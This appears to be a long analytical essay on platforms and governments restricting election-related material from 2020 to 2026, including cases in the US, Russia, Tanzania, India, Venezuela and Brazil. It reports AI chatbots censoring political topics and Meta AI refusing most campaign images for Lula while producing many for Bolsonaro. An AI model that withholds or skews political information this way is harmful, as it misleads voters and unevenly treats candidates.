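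A chatbot can also have a low error rate because it rarely answers. In Schaul and Duncan's test, ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode made the fewest mistakes about congressional districts because they usually did not name one. After the reporters contacted Amazon, the company stopped its Alexa assistant from making voter guides. That was a reasonable response to errors, but it also shows how quickly one company can withdraw a type of political information.

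Tests of political censorship check whether a model withholds answers for reasons other than accuracy. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They distinguished hard censorship, where a model refuses or returns an error, from soft censorship, where it answers but omits or plays down important facts. They found some of both in models from different countries, mostly on subjects sensitive to each developer's home audience.

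The clearest evidence concerns Chinese models. In January 2025 the testing company Promptfoo asked DeepSeek's R1 model 1,360 questions on subjects sensitive in China, and it refused about 85% of them. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, found that Chinese models refused questions about Chinese politics more often than models from elsewhere, and gave shorter and less accurate answers when they did respond. Yet a later DeepSeek model answered ISD's questions about American elections much as its rivals did. Testing a model on foreign politics can therefore miss censorship that affects only voters in the model's home country.

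Soft censorship is harder to detect because the tester must already know what is missing. Researchers can check whether a model mentions the Tiananmen Square massacre because the facts are well established. But if a chatbot omits a week-old report of a falsified vote count, it may have done so because it was instructed to, because only one source reported it, or because its search missed the page, and the voter sees the same answer in each case.

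## Cases from 2020 to 2025

Audits and error rates describe how platforms treat political material on average. Only particular cases can show whether a company has ever hidden true evidence of electoral wrongdoing. In some of the best-known cases, American companies acted mostly on their own initiative, while in others a government gave orders or made threats.

### Hunter Biden's laptop

On 14 October 2020, 20 days before the US presidential election, the *New York Post* published emails that it said came from a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter. One email suggested that Hunter had introduced his father, then vice-president, to an adviser to a Ukrainian energy company that was paying Hunter. The story was damaging to Biden as a candidate, but it was not evidence about how the election was conducted.

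Twitter stopped users from posting links to the story or opening existing ones, Fortune (2020) reported. The company said the story contained private information, such as email addresses, and broke its rule against hacked material. Facebook let people share the story but reduced its reach while waiting for fact-checkers.

Twitter lifted the link block after two days, saying that the private information was by then widely available elsewhere, according to NDTV. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, called the block wrong. But Twitter insisted that the *Post* delete its earlier tweets about the story, and kept the newspaper from tweeting until 30 October, according to Axios' *Twitter unlocks New York Post's account* (2020). The *Post* therefore could not tweet for 16 of the last 20 days of the campaign. Facebook's demotion was shorter, lasting five or seven days, Mark Zuckerberg said in a 2022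 podcast interview.

The companies had some reason for caution. Russian hackers had leaked Democratic emails during the 2016 campaign, and other news organisations could not validate the *Post*'s story at the time, according to DW. But the story the companies restricted was at least partly true. Reporters later authenticated some of the emails, and prosecutors used the laptop as evidence in Hunter Biden's 2024 trial on gun charges.

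Twitter's intervention and Facebook's demotion of the article did not keep it from voters. The analytics company Zignal Labs found that sharing of the article on Twitter nearly doubled after Twitter intervened. Facebook announced its demotion the same day, and the demotion might have worked better if the company had kept quiet about it.

#### The Twitter Files and Zuckerberg's letter

After buying Twitter in October 2022, Elon Musk gave internal documents, which he called the Twitter Files, to journalists he had chosen. The documents showed Twitter employees disagreeing about whether the hacked-materials rule covered the laptop story, since they had no proof of a hack. Public Knowledge's *What Platforms Got Right and Wrong Dealing with 2024 Elections Content* points out that Matt Taibbi, one of the journalists, found no evidence that the government had pushed Twitter to suppress the story.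 But the files were a selection, so they cannot rule out pressure that those documents don't show.

Another batch of the Twitter Files showed that employees could tag an account to keep it out of trending topics or search results. Twitter had denied shadow banning, but it defined the term narrowly, as hiding posts from everyone except their author. The owners of tagged accounts may have suspected something, but they had no way to confirm it until the company's change of ownership led to the files' release.

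In August 2024 Zuckerberg wrote to Jim Jordan, a Republican congressman who was investigating the platforms. Zuckerberg said that the FBI had warned Facebook before the 2020 election about a possible Russian disinformation operation concerning the Biden family. He also wrote that "in retrospect, we shouldn't have demoted the story", and that Facebook no longer demotes posts in the United States while waiting for fact-checkers.

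The letter is evidence of a general warning, but not of an order to demote this story. Critics of the FBI can still reasonably complain that the bureau had held the laptop since December 2019, so it could have told the companies that the laptop was real. Neither the letter nor the Twitter Files provides evidence of how many votes the restrictions changed.

### The JD Vance dossier

Four years later, platforms restricted material embarrassing to the other party. On 26 September 2024 the journalist Ken Klippenstein published a 271-page file that Donald Trump's campaign had compiled on JD Vance's weaknesses before choosing him as the vice-presidential candidate. Iranian hackers had allegedly stolen it. Klippenstein says in *The Empire Strikes Back* that major news organisations had held the file for months without publishing it, and that nobody was calling it fake.

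X suspended Klippenstein the same day and stopped users from posting the link. According to Stars and Stripes (2024), X said he had broken its rules by exposing Vance's addresses and most of his Social Security number. Klippenstein replied that he had posted only a link on X and that anyone could buy the information. Meta also blocked links to the newsletter, and Google stopped people from sharing the file through Google Drive. Klippenstein says these companies acted because of the file's alleged Iranian origin.

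Engadget's *X suspends journalist Ken Klippenstein after he published J.D. Vance dossier* (2024) describes how Twitter changed its rule on hacked material after the laptop affair. The new rule allowed reporting on such material but not links to it if the hacker, or someone working with the hacker, had published it. A journalist acting independently would not have broken this rule, which may be why X relied on its privacy rule instead. The privacy objection had some substance, and removing a few lines from the dossier would have met it.

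Musk, X's owner, had endorsed Trump in July, so he also had a political motive. In October the *New York Times* reported, citing two unnamed people, that Trump's campaign had contacted X about stopping the links. X called the suspension temporary, but Klippenstein said the company had privately told him it was permanent, according to Common Dreams' *'This Is Political,' Journalist Who Published Vance Dossier Says* (2024). X restored his account in October.

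The file was at most a damaging story, made up largely of things Vance had said or done in public, and anyone could still read it on Klippenstein's own site. But within about two days, three of the largest companies had blocked the main ways of sharing it. Having many platforms gives the least protection when several block the same material at once. The companies did not need to coordinate, because each had a rule that could justify a block.

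### YouTube's rule on the 2020 election

In December 2020, YouTube began removing videos that falsely claimed widespread fraud or errors had changed the result of that year's election. It waited until the "safe harbor" date, the deadline by which states can settle disputes and be sure that Congress will accept their results, so the rule could not hide evidence when it was most useful to a court or a recount. The rule also allowed reports of a few illegal votes, unless someone used them to claim that fraud had decided the election.

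The company ended the rule on 2 June 2023, after removing tens of thousands of videos, according to YouTube's *An update on our approach to US election misinformation*. Most of these presumably repeated claims that courts and recounts had rejected. But YouTube also removed material that showed the claims in order to report or refute them:

- In March 2022 it suspended *Rising*, a news programme produced by *The Hill*, for a week after the programme aired clips in which Trump said the election had been rigged.
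- In June 2022 it removed a video from the congressional committee investigating the attack on the Capitol, because the video included a false fraud claim without enough context.

These removals resemble YouTube's earlier mistakes with videos of Syrian war crimes. YouTube has not said how many of the tens of thousands of videos were news or official footage.

When YouTube dropped its rule against U.S. election denialism in 2023, it said the rule curbed some misinformation but might also curtail political speech "without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence or other real-world harm". Axios asked how YouTube had reached that judgement, and a spokesperson referred to the same statement (*YouTube reverses misinformation policy to allow U.S. election denialism*, 2023). YouTube kept its rules against false voting instructions and false claims that could discourage voting.

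Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate called the decision "fundamentally dangerous", according to CJR's *The tech platforms have surrendered in the fight over election-related misinformation* (2023). Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who founded FactCheck.org, argued that checking claims is better than blocking them. By June 2023 the rule carried little risk of hiding an undiscovered fraud, and its main harm was probably to reporting and the historical record.

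### Russia's Smart Voting app

Smart Voting was a project by allies of the jailed Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Its app told voters in each district which candidate had the best chance of beating the ruling party's candidate. Apple and Google removed the app from their Russian app stores on 17 September 2021, the first of three days of voting in the parliamentary election.

Roskomnadzor, the Russian internet regulator, had ordered the companies on 19 August to disable the app because of its links to Navalny's outlawed Anti-Corruption Foundation, according to Meduza (2021). On 16 September it threatened them with large fines. Russian officials also threatened Google employees by name, sources told the *New York Times*. A source quoted by RFE/RL described "bullying tactics and threats of arrest" against Apple employees.

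The removal was obvious without an investigation because the app disappeared from the stores in Russia, though people elsewhere could still download it. Navalny's aide Leonid Volkov said Apple and Google had given in to blackmail (Meyer, 2021, *Apple and Google's removal of opposition voting app in Russia draws ire*). The Kremlin called the removal compliance with the law.

Telegram, a messaging service, also removed Smart Voting's bot during the election. According to The Moscow Times' *Navalny Accuses Google, Apple of Becoming Putin's 'Accomplices'* (2021), Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, said it had followed Apple's and Google's lead because the two firms set the terms for app makers. Apple and Google control the app stores on nearly all phones outside China, so a government that can intimidate both may also influence services it has not threatened directly.

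In Besley and Prat's model, a government captures media outlets by paying them. Threatening to arrest a company's employees costs a government much less, and avoiding those arrests can matter more to the company than any amount of advertising revenue. The foreign networks that Russian activists used in 2011 were probably harder to pressure, but by 2021 foreign companies with employees in Moscow were vulnerable too.

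The app was campaign material. It advised people on how to vote and contained no evidence about the count, although Navalny alleged that Vladimir Putin had forged the results.

### Tanzania after the 2025 vote

Tanzania's president, Samia Suluhu Hassan, won 98% of the official vote on 29 October 2025 after the authorities excluded her two main challengers. Security forces killed protesters over the following days. allAfrica's *No Accountability One Year After Tanzania Election Violence* (2026) reports at least 518 deaths, while the opposition and rights groups say more than 1,000 people were shot. The government cut off the internet for five days and had blocked X since May.

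In October the communications regulator asked Meta to restrict 17 items posted by a user in the United States. They included corruption allegations against Hassan and calls for peaceful protest. According to a Meta transparency report quoted by Nairobi Leo, the company risked having its services blocked if it refused. Meta removed two items for breaking its own rules and made the other 15 unavailable in Tanzania.

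Meta's restrictions in early December are more relevant to accountability. They affected two exiled activists, Mange Kimambi and Maria Sarungi Tsehai, a few days before protests planned for 9 December. Kimambi had more than 2.5 million Instagram followers and had been posting hundreds of photographs of the dead and wounded, which Tanzanians sent her on WhatsApp, according to The Standard's *Meta suspends Tanzania activists for showing election killings* (2025).

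Meta restricted Sarungi's Instagram account inside Tanzania after a legal order from the regulator. It removed Kimambi's accounts, saying that she had recreated accounts it had previously taken down. Kimambi objects that her last violation was a month before the removal, according to allAfrica's *Meta Confirms Tanzania-Ordered Restriction On Activist Maria Sarungi* (2025). Meta says in its report that it notified the user whose access it restricted, but Sarungi says nobody told her, according to ITWeb Africa's *Meta blocks Tanzania activists' accounts in post-election crackdown*.

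The legal ground affected who could see each account. Foreign journalists and Tanzanians abroad could still see Sarungi's, but Kimambi's disappeared everywhere because Meta removed it under its own rules. Kimambi may have broken those rules, but the regulator had asked Meta to act and got a wider removal than local law alone would have produced.

Access Now's *Tanzanian authorities and Meta must reverse course and respect human rights* (2025) criticises Meta for not challenging the government's demand. In Meta's defence, if it had refused, all Tanzanians might have lost access to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp soon after a blackout. But the restriction gave the government what it wanted without the unpopularity of another shutdown.

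Of these cases, Kimambi's photographs come closest to true evidence of electoral wrongdoing hidden by a platform. Shooting people who protest against an election is an extreme form of intimidation. The killings are well documented, but that does not establish where and when each photograph was taken. The photographs were not evidence about the count itself, which international observers had already judged fraudulent. A year later, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch were still accusing the authorities of failing to hold the security forces accountable.

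### Vote-theft allegations in India

In August 2025 Rahul Gandhi, a leader of India's opposition Congress party, accused the Election Commission of allowing fake entries in voter rolls to swing elections. The Chief Election Commissioner, Gyanesh Kumar, replied that claiming vote theft without evidence was an attempt to mislead the public, according to *Election Commission slams 'Vote theft' allegations in Bihar SIR* (2025) in Organiser, a magazine aligned with the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP).

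Some allegations are stronger than others. The Reporters' Collective's *The Electoral Roll Project* reports that a senior election official in Uttar Pradesh admitted in October 2026 that the commission's software had generated more than 85,000 voter-deletion forms without giving a reason. The admission supports complaints about the later revision of the rolls, but does not prove that fake voters decided earlier elections.

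Gandhi's allegations reached a national audience, so platforms did not keep them from voters. The best-documented removals involve other material about the commission, and several happened in 2026.

#### A genuine document in Kerala

In March 2026 an official election document went out in Kerala with the seal of the state's BJP on it. The election commission withdrew it and called the seal a "purely clerical error", according to Deccan Chronicle's *BJP Seal On EC Letter*. Police then sent notices to 270 accounts on X, 200 Facebook pages and 90 Instagram accounts that had shared the image. Those affected included journalists and opposition politicians.

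South First, one of the outlets whose posts the Kerala police wanted removed, points out that the police were reporting to the Election Commission because an election was under way. The commission, which had made the mistake, therefore controlled the police who tried to remove the evidence of it. Udaya News' *EC circular row intensifies in Kerala as police crack down* reports that Facebook and Instagram took the posts down, while several stayed up on X.

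The document was genuine, and voters had good reason to want to see it because it raised doubts about the commission's neutrality. A careless official could have forwarded a party's copy without meaning to help anyone, so the document does not prove electoral wrongdoing. The image had already spread widely, and the removals kept the story in the news.

#### Orders that nobody can trace

Larger removals followed in October 2026, during protests demanding Kumar's resignation. Instagram blocked Indian users from seeing a video by the legal news site LiveLaw (2026) that explained what the commission had told the Supreme Court about its own conduct. The video accurately reported on a public document and did not present evidence of wrongdoing, so Instagram's removals were not limited to false allegations.

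It is hard to find out who ordered such blocks. The Indian government can use one law to order a platform to block material on grounds such as national security, and another to notify it of unlawful content (Hindustan Times, *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained*, 2026). An IT ministry official told Hindustan Times that the ministry was not issuing the orders (*Takedown orders not issued by Meity*, 2026). Government rules do not require anyone to inform the user, though a High Court has since held that notice is essential. Meta tells users in most countries which authority asked for a restriction, but not in India.

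The Indian government sent Instagram, Facebook and YouTube about 195,000 blocking orders between March and July 2026, according to an *Indian Express* report cited by Alt News. Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, up from 28,000 in the same period of 2025, according to Surya and Usmani's *Blocked, never told why*. Both totals can include fraud, abuse and other material unrelated to politics, so neither measures political censorship. Meta also says its reports now include content that some countries require it to restrict automatically.

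#### Earlier orders in 2024

In April 2024, during India's general election, the Election Commission ordered X to take down four posts by politicians from four parties, including the BJP. According to The Hindu, X hid the posts in India but published the order and said it disagreed with it. Anyone could therefore check that the posts were ordinary campaign material.

The same month, YouTube blocked the news channel Bolta Hindustan on government orders. Article 14's *How Social Media Platforms Work Hand-in-Hand With The Modi Govt* reports that the channel's operator mistook YouTube's warning for a scam, and that the channel went offline 12 hours later. YouTube's email named the laws the government had used. Reuters Institute's *Indian journalists turned to YouTube to dodge Modi's censorship* reports that, according to journalists, videos about the Election Commission were being restricted.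 The suppressed material may have included true evidence of wrongdoing, but a legal citation is not enough to show whether it did, so the case should not be counted as an established example.

### Venezuela's tally sheets

Venezuela's presidential election of 28 July 2024 comes closest to the example of the poll worker's photograph, except that thousands of people took part. The electoral council announced that Nicolás Maduro had won with 5.1 million votes, but did not publish results by polling station. The opposition then published the tally sheets.

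Every party's representative at a Venezuelan polling station is entitled to a printed copy of the tally sheet. The opposition had often failed to collect and protect these copies in earlier elections, so this time its volunteers planned ahead. According to ABC News, they scanned a QR code on each sheet to send the figures straight to a central team. The opposition first announced that it held more than 70% of the sheets, and later more than 80%.

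On the 73.2% of sheets it had, the opposition counted 6,275,182 votes for its candidate, Edmundo González, and 2,759,256 for Maduro, according to Global Voices (2024). These sheets alone gave González over a million more votes than the council had given Maduro nationwide.

The journalist Eugenio Martínez asked people who had photographed the sheet at their polling station to compare their photograph with the published copy. Hundreds posted their photographs on X, according to Global Voices' *In a historic move, Venezuelans work together to expose Maduro's electoral fraud* (2024). To avoid detection, a forger would have had to match these photographs without knowing which sheets people had photographed.

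The government objected that some sheets lacked signatures. But an Associated Press review published by PBS points out that soldiers, police and ruling-party supporters had kept some opposition representatives out of polling stations, which would explain missing signatures. The review found that the sheets cast doubt on the official result. The Carter Center (2025), an American organisation that had observers there, concluded that the election could not be considered democratic.

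The authorities did try to hide the evidence. VE sin Filtro's *Digital Censorship and Repression During Venezuela's Presidential Elections* (2025) documents blocks on 79 websites and DNS servers, the computers that look up web addresses, between the start of the campaign and Maduro's inauguration in January 2025. The targets included sites that published results from the tally sheets. VE sin Filtro reported at the time that most large internet providers blocked the *Wall Street Journal*'s site hours after it ran an article by the opposition leader María Corina Machado. In August 2024, Maduro ordered a block on X, where voters had been comparing their photographs.

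By then, copies of the evidence were in too many places to suppress. The opposition had the original paper records and its own website, foreign newspapers had the figures, and Venezuelans could use software to get around the blocks. The government and internet providers imposed the restrictions. The platforms did not, and some helped the evidence spread. A lone witness with one photograph would have had none of these protections.

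Maduro stayed in power despite the evidence and began a new term in January 2025. Information is only one part of accountability. No Venezuelan institution with the power to correct the result was willing to do so, and even perfect protection for evidence online would not have changed that.

### How many cases involved true evidence

| Case | Kind of material | True evidence of electoral wrongdoing? | How people found out |
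|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop story, 2020 | Damaging story | No | Users met the block, and Facebook announced its demotion |
| Vance dossier, 2024 | Damaging story, at most | No | The author lost his account and users saw error messages |
| YouTube's rule, 2020–23 | Mostly false fraud claims, with some news and official footage | No established example | YouTube announced the rule |
| Smart Voting, 2021 | Campaign material | No | The app vanished from the stores |
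| Tanzania, 2025 | Photographs of killings, corruption allegations and calls to protest | Probably, counting the killings as intimidation | Accounts vanished, and Meta disclosed the demands |
| India, 2024–26 | Allegations and reporting about the Election Commission, and campaign posts | Not established | Some users received notices or noticed missing posts |
| Venezuela, 2024 | Tally sheets | Yes, but the government restricted them and they got through | Engineers tested which sites were blocked |

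A company restricted the material in six of these seven cases. One of the six, Tanzania, probably involved true evidence of electoral wrongdoing, and a government had asked for action there. None of the cases is an established example of a company hiding true evidence of a falsified count. The Venezuelan tally sheets were such evidence, but platforms did not suppress them.

The cases are not a random sample, so these numbers are not a rate. The sample leans towards famous disputes, large countries and open removals. In each of the six company cases, people learned of the restriction because a user noticed something missing or the company announced it, not through an outside audit. A quiet demotion would probably have produced neither a complaint nor a notice.

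#### What zero known cases can rule out

Suppose companies have hidden true evidence of a falsified count N times, and each instance independently has a probability p of coming to light. The chance that the public knows of none is (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. This gives the largest N for which that chance is still at least 5%:

| Chance that any one case comes to light | Largest number of cases that could plausibly all stay hidden |
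|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 2% | 148 |

The table gives upper limits, and the true number could be zero. The lack of known cases is reassuring if most suppression comes to light, but it is weak evidence that suppression is rare if only 2% does. Nobody knows p, the chance that a case comes to light, and it is probably much higher for removing a famous newspaper's story than for demoting one witness's post.

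A few disclosures suggest that hidden restrictions do occur. In August 2026 Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security demanded that Meta adjust the algorithm of Threads, its text-based network, to limit posts about a traffic incident. Meta says in *Content Restrictions Case studies* that it kept the topic off the network's list of trending subjects but left the posts in feeds and search results. The incident was unrelated to an election, but a government could make the same demand about a disputed vote count. Users would have found it very hard to discover the demand if Meta had not published it.

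Companies can also change their enforcement without announcing it for months. In March 2021, Twitter stopped enforcing its rule against false claims about the 2020 election, but it did not say so until January 2022, according to CJR. That change let more material through, but a company could also start enforcing a rule without announcing it.

Official statistics miss some cases even when a company reports honestly. Meta's count of restrictions under local law leaves out anything it removed for breaking its own rules, even if a government had asked for the removal. Kimambi's accounts would not appear in that count, although Meta mentioned the demand in a separate case study. In India, blocking orders under one of the two laws are confidential, and X stopped sharing its takedown data after Musk bought it, according to Newslaundry's *Takedown orders surge on Meta amid crackdown on posts mocking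 Modi* (2026).

Some errors inflate the count instead. Politicians gain from claiming censorship, and users can mistake a technical fault for suppression, as they apparently did during TikTok's outage in January 2026. Counting every complaint would therefore greatly overstate the number of cases, though requiring good evidence, as here, understates it.

That requirement especially excludes the cases that matter most. Journalists, courts and rival parties examined and compared the Venezuelan tally sheets and established that they were genuine. If a platform had hidden a single polling station's sheet within minutes, perhaps nobody would have made the comparison. Even if the suppression was later discovered, the sheet would probably be recorded as an unproven allegation, and a count of suppressed true evidence would leave it out.

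## Meta in the Brazilian and American elections of 2026

In October 2026, Brazil's president, an American protest coalition and a candidate for the US Senate each accused Meta of interfering with their campaigning shortly before a vote. Meta mostly blamed technical faults and automated systems. The disputes concern campaign and turnout material, not evidence of electoral wrongdoing. They are still a useful test of how much outsiders can establish during an election, because Meta had to explain itself within days and, in Brazil, faced the threat of fines.

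### Lula's complaints

Brazil's President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, of the left-wing Workers' Party, was running for re-election against Flávio Bolsonaro, a right-wing senator and son of former president Jair Bolsonaro. Flávio Bolsonaro led the first round on 4 October by 47% to 45%, and a runoff was set for 25 October, according to *Meta tells Brazil's electoral court it treats Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro equally* (Savarese, 2026). Much of the campaign took place on Meta's services. *Meta Moderation Failures Loom Over Brazil's Runoff Presidential Election* (Dias, 2026) reports that more than 70% of Brazilians rely on Instagram as their main source of news.

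Lula's coalition said it could not pay to promote its Instagram posts for nearly 24 hours on 9 and 10 October (Williams, 2026, *Brazil, Meta fined 1.2 million*). Meta attributed this to a global failure. On 10 October the campaign petitioned Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE), accusing Meta of favouring Bolsonaro.

In that petition and later filings, Wallace reports, the campaign alleged that Meta had restricted sharing of some of Lula's posts. It also complained that Meta's automatic translation had made comments calling Bolsonaro a future prisoner call him a future president instead. This could be an ordinary translation error, since the Portuguese word for prisoner in those comments, *presidiário*, looks much like *presidente*.

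The campaign also said that Bolsonaro's videos were getting 2.6 times as many views as Lula's, although Bolsonaro had fewer followers. Meta admitted a worldwide fault in how it counted video views. If the fault affected only the number on the screen, voters still saw the videos, and Lula only looked less popular. If Instagram used the faulty counts in its ranking, it may also have shown the videos to fewer people. Paid promotion may also explain part of the gap, since Bolsonaro's campaign spent $1.3 million on Meta's services, three times as much as Lula's.

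The best evidence that Meta restricted Lula's campaign is a set of internal messages, reported by the newspaper *Folha de S. Paulo*, in which Meta staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts faced restrictions that Bolsonaro's did not. Staff blamed "technical issues" for preventing the campaign from promoting posts, according to *Brazil Shows Platform Illiberalism is Big Tech's New Normal* (Iglesias Keller, Gorwa and Magalhães, 2026). The messages therefore support both Lula's claim of unequal treatment and Meta's claim that it was a mistake. Staff writing to colleagues have less reason to mislead than a press office does, but they might not know about an instruction from senior managers.

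### Campaign images for one candidate

Brazilians vote by typing a candidate's number into a machine, 13 for Lula and 22 for Flávio Bolsonaro. In mid-October, users discovered that Meta AI, the assistant built into WhatsApp and Meta's other apps, would make a campaign image for "Flávio" and "22" with the candidate's real photograph, but refused to make an equivalent image for Lula. Meta AI produced images of Lula for people outside Brazil, which suggests that Meta had blocked them specifically in Brazil.

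Meta said it had temporarily stopped its assistant from recommending candidates or generating images of them, to comply with Brazilian electoral rules. It had since extended the block to requests that used only a candidate's first name and number, according to Meio News' *Lula x Fávio* (2026).

That statement suggests an innocent explanation. A filter that looked for candidates' names could have caught "Lula 13" and missed "Flávio 22", because "Lula" clearly refers to one politician while Flávio is a common first name. If so, adding the missing terms should have removed most of the difference in how the two candidates were treated. But Dias reports that after the change, Meta AI still made images of Bolsonaro with little encouragement and still refused to make images of Lula. Meta may simply have repaired the filter badly, since users can describe a candidate in many ways.

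Meta's own figures confirm the inequality. *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens sobre campanhas* (Macia, 2026) reports that Meta told the court the assistant had refused 98.1% of requests for images relating to Lula and 24.7% of requests for images supporting Bolsonaro. At those rates, 1,000 requests for each candidate would have produced 19 images for Lula and 753 for Bolsonaro. The figures do not show how many voters saw the images or whether Lula's supporters made theirs with another company's tool.

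A columnist asked Meta AI to explain the difference, and it replied that there should not have been a difference and that the one she or he described violated a core principle of electoral law. This reply was not an admission by Meta, because a chatbot generates a plausible answer to such a question, usually without access to the records of why a filter blocked something.

### The 1,100 user reports

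Ordinary users complained as well. CTRL+Z, a Brazilian non-profit that Dias co-founded and directs, opened a survey soon after the first round and by 15 October had received more than 1,100 reports of blocked accounts, removed posts, restricted features and sudden falls in reach. Over 90% came from Lula's supporters.

That percentage is very weak evidence of whether Meta treated the two sides differently, because people chose whether to respond. Suppose Meta had wrongly restricted 100,000 supporters of each candidate, and 1% of those who supported Lula and 0.1% of those who supported Bolsonaro filled in the survey. CTRL+Z would have received 1,000 reports from Lula's supporters and 100 from Bolsonaro's, so 91% of the reports would have come from Lula's supporters even though Meta had treated both sides equally.

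A large difference in response rates is plausible. Lula's campaign was publicly accusing Meta of bias, so his supporters had more reason to notice a problem, blame the company and look for somewhere to report it.

The reports are more useful individually. Some concern activists' posts that Meta apparently misclassified as terrorism or child sexual abuse material, and a reviewer with the post and the removal notice could check whether the label was wrong. Several reports of the same wrong label from the same hour might also reveal a shared fault. To compare the two sides, though, researchers would need a random sample of all the Brazilian accounts that Meta restricted that month, including those whose owners never complained.

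### The court's orders

On 15 October the TSE ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay R$500,000 a day, and the full court confirmed the order the next day. Meta missed a 72-hour deadline to provide information. On 19 October the court gave it another 24 hours and demanded details of how its recommendation algorithms worked, figures on the reach and performance of both campaigns' ads, and reports on its investigations into fake accounts. The court also asked about AI-generated material that should have been labelled. MercoPress' *Meta races the clock to prove to Brazil’s electoral court* (2026) reported that the daily fine would double to R$1 million if Meta failed to show it had complied.

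The court asked Meta to prove equal treatment rather than asking Lula's campaign to prove bias. This made sense because only Meta had the records. But it also meant Meta could fail the test by giving poor answers, even if it had treated the candidates equally.

Meta replied on 20 October with a list of 17 measures, including a promise that a person would review within two hours any automatic restriction on either presidential campaign's ad account. The company again denied political bias and attributed the incidents to technical limitations. It had earlier said it was unfortunate that "minor technical issues are being spun into a political narrative". The two-hour promise covered only the two campaigns, so it would not have helped the activists who wrote to CTRL+Z.

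Bolsonaro's campaign also complained to the TSE that Meta had treated it unfairly, and joined the case. EFE's *El Tribunal Electoral de Brasil da 24 horas a Meta* (2026) reports that both campaigns said the platforms were harming their political content. If Bolsonaro's complaint was accurate, it supports Meta's account of widespread faults. But a campaign has a reason to claim the same treatment when its rival is winning public sympathy as a victim of censorship, and Meta has published nothing in support of Bolsonaro's complaint that is comparable to the image figures.

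Brazil's electoral prosecutors told the court that Meta had still not fully complied and, in particular, had not explained how Meta AI handled material about each candidate. They argued that the errors differed between the candidates and that this weakened Meta's technical explanation. Federal prosecutors, who had opened their own inquiry on 14 October, filed a civil suit against Meta a week later.

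Lula won the runoff with 51.8% of the valid votes, although many polls had predicted a Bolsonaro victory. Meta's faults therefore did not change the winner. By 19 October, when hundreds of people protested outside Meta's office in São Paulo, the refusals of Lula images had become a national story. The faults may have drawn more attention to Lula's campaign than the restricted posts and ads would have. Nobody has estimated how many votes Lula lost because of the faults or gained from the publicity.

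### What the fine punished

On 10 November the TSE unanimously fined Meta R$7.5 million, about $1.3 million, for complying late and incompletely with its orders. The fine was R$500,000 a day for three days and R$1 million a day for six days. Marco Aurélio Bellizze, the judge in charge of the case, said that Meta had replaced the court's deadlines with its own, filed reports in English and made general statements that were difficult to verify. He also said that it had obeyed some parts of the orders incompletely and others not at all.

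News reports gave different reasons for the fine. EFE's *La justicia de Brasil condena a Meta por dar trato desigual* (2026) said the court had punished Meta for treating the candidates unequally. Maia's *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão sobre eleições* (2026) attributed the fine to missed deadlines and incomplete, opaque information, which fits Bellizze's reasons better. EFE's version has some basis, since Bellizze also said Meta had reduced the gap in image refusals without proving that it now treated the two candidates identically.

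The court did not find that Meta had deliberately tried to unbalance the election. Bellizze said that conclusion was impossible without "robust proof" of intent from a separate proceeding. He rejected requests to raise the fine to R$10 million and to punish Meta for an affront to the court. The decision did not clear Meta of deliberate bias either, because the case was about whether the company had obeyed the orders. No court or prosecutor has publicly established deliberate favouritism, though the federal prosecutors' suit or another case could still produce new evidence.

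The evidence most relevant to intent may stay hidden. Meta used technical documents about its algorithms to argue that it had distributed both candidates' posts fairly, but the TSE kept those documents under seal as trade secrets, so Lula's lawyers cannot examine them. The lawyers can see the rest of Meta's evidence of compliance, but they may read some of it only at the court, without making copies.

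The $1.3 million fine was trivial for Meta, which had revenue of $201 billion in 2025 and takes in that much in less than four minutes. Jornal de Brasília's *Multa de R$ 7,5 mi aplicada à Meta por tratamento desigual* (2026) reports that the fine goes to Brazil's public fund for political parties, not to Lula's party. The orders probably mattered more than the fine, because they produced the image figures and a faster review process before the runoff.

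### The No Kings suspension

On Saturday 17 October the No Kings coalition, which organises protests against the Trump administration, held a national day of action to encourage early voting in the midterm elections. An open letter to Mark Zuckerberg from the No Kings Coalition (2026) gives these times for what happened to its Instagram account:

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1:30 p.m. | Meta suspends the account, hiding the page and locking out its administrators |
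| 3:03 p.m. | The page becomes visible again, and Meta admits by email that it took the account offline by mistake |
| 5:41 p.m. | Administrators regain access |

The public could not see the page for about an hour and a half, and the organisers did not regain control of it for more than four hours. For most of that time, anyone who visited the page would have thought the problem was over, but the coalition still could not post.

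The coalition also says that the hashtag #NoKings stopped showing posts on Instagram's desktop site for part of the afternoon, and that it received reports of other early-voting material disappearing. These reports have the same weakness as CTRL+Z's survey, but the claim about the hashtag is specific, and Meta could check it against its logs. It also matters more, because suspending one account should not have affected other people's posts.

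On the day of the suspension, Andy Stone, Meta's vice-president of communications, said that unusually frequent posting, sharing or commenting had triggered it. The next day he said that engineers had traced it mainly to a tool using Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He said the tool was reading profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts, which Meta's security systems had mistaken for hostile bot traffic. According to IANS's *US Senators press Meta over No Kings lackout* (2026), Stone said that an automated review had restored the account about an hour later, but that restoring the administrators' access took longer.

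The change could be innocent. Both versions describe software reacting to unusual activity, and engineers often revise a first guess after reading the logs. But Stone made the first version public before anyone had confirmed it, and the second leaves open who was using the tool. If it was the coalition's own staff, Meta's systems made an understandable mistake about one busy account, but if strangers were using it to read the coalition's posts, an opponent could get almost any account suspended the same way.

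#### Questions to Meta

The coalition asked Meta eight sets of questions, including which rule the account had supposedly broken, whether Meta would release the enforcement logs, and whether it had discussed No Kings with the Trump administration. On 22 October, five Democratic senators asked Meta whether a person or a program had removed the account and requested records of any discussions with the administration. They wanted answers by 29 October. Fourteen attorneys general also questioned the company.

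Such questions justify looking for government pressure but are not evidence of it. IANS notes that the senators' letter does not establish that the administration directed the suspension. Meta denies deliberate interference and has apologised for the error. Wallace wrote on 3 November that Meta's explanations for the autumn cases had satisfied few of the people affected.

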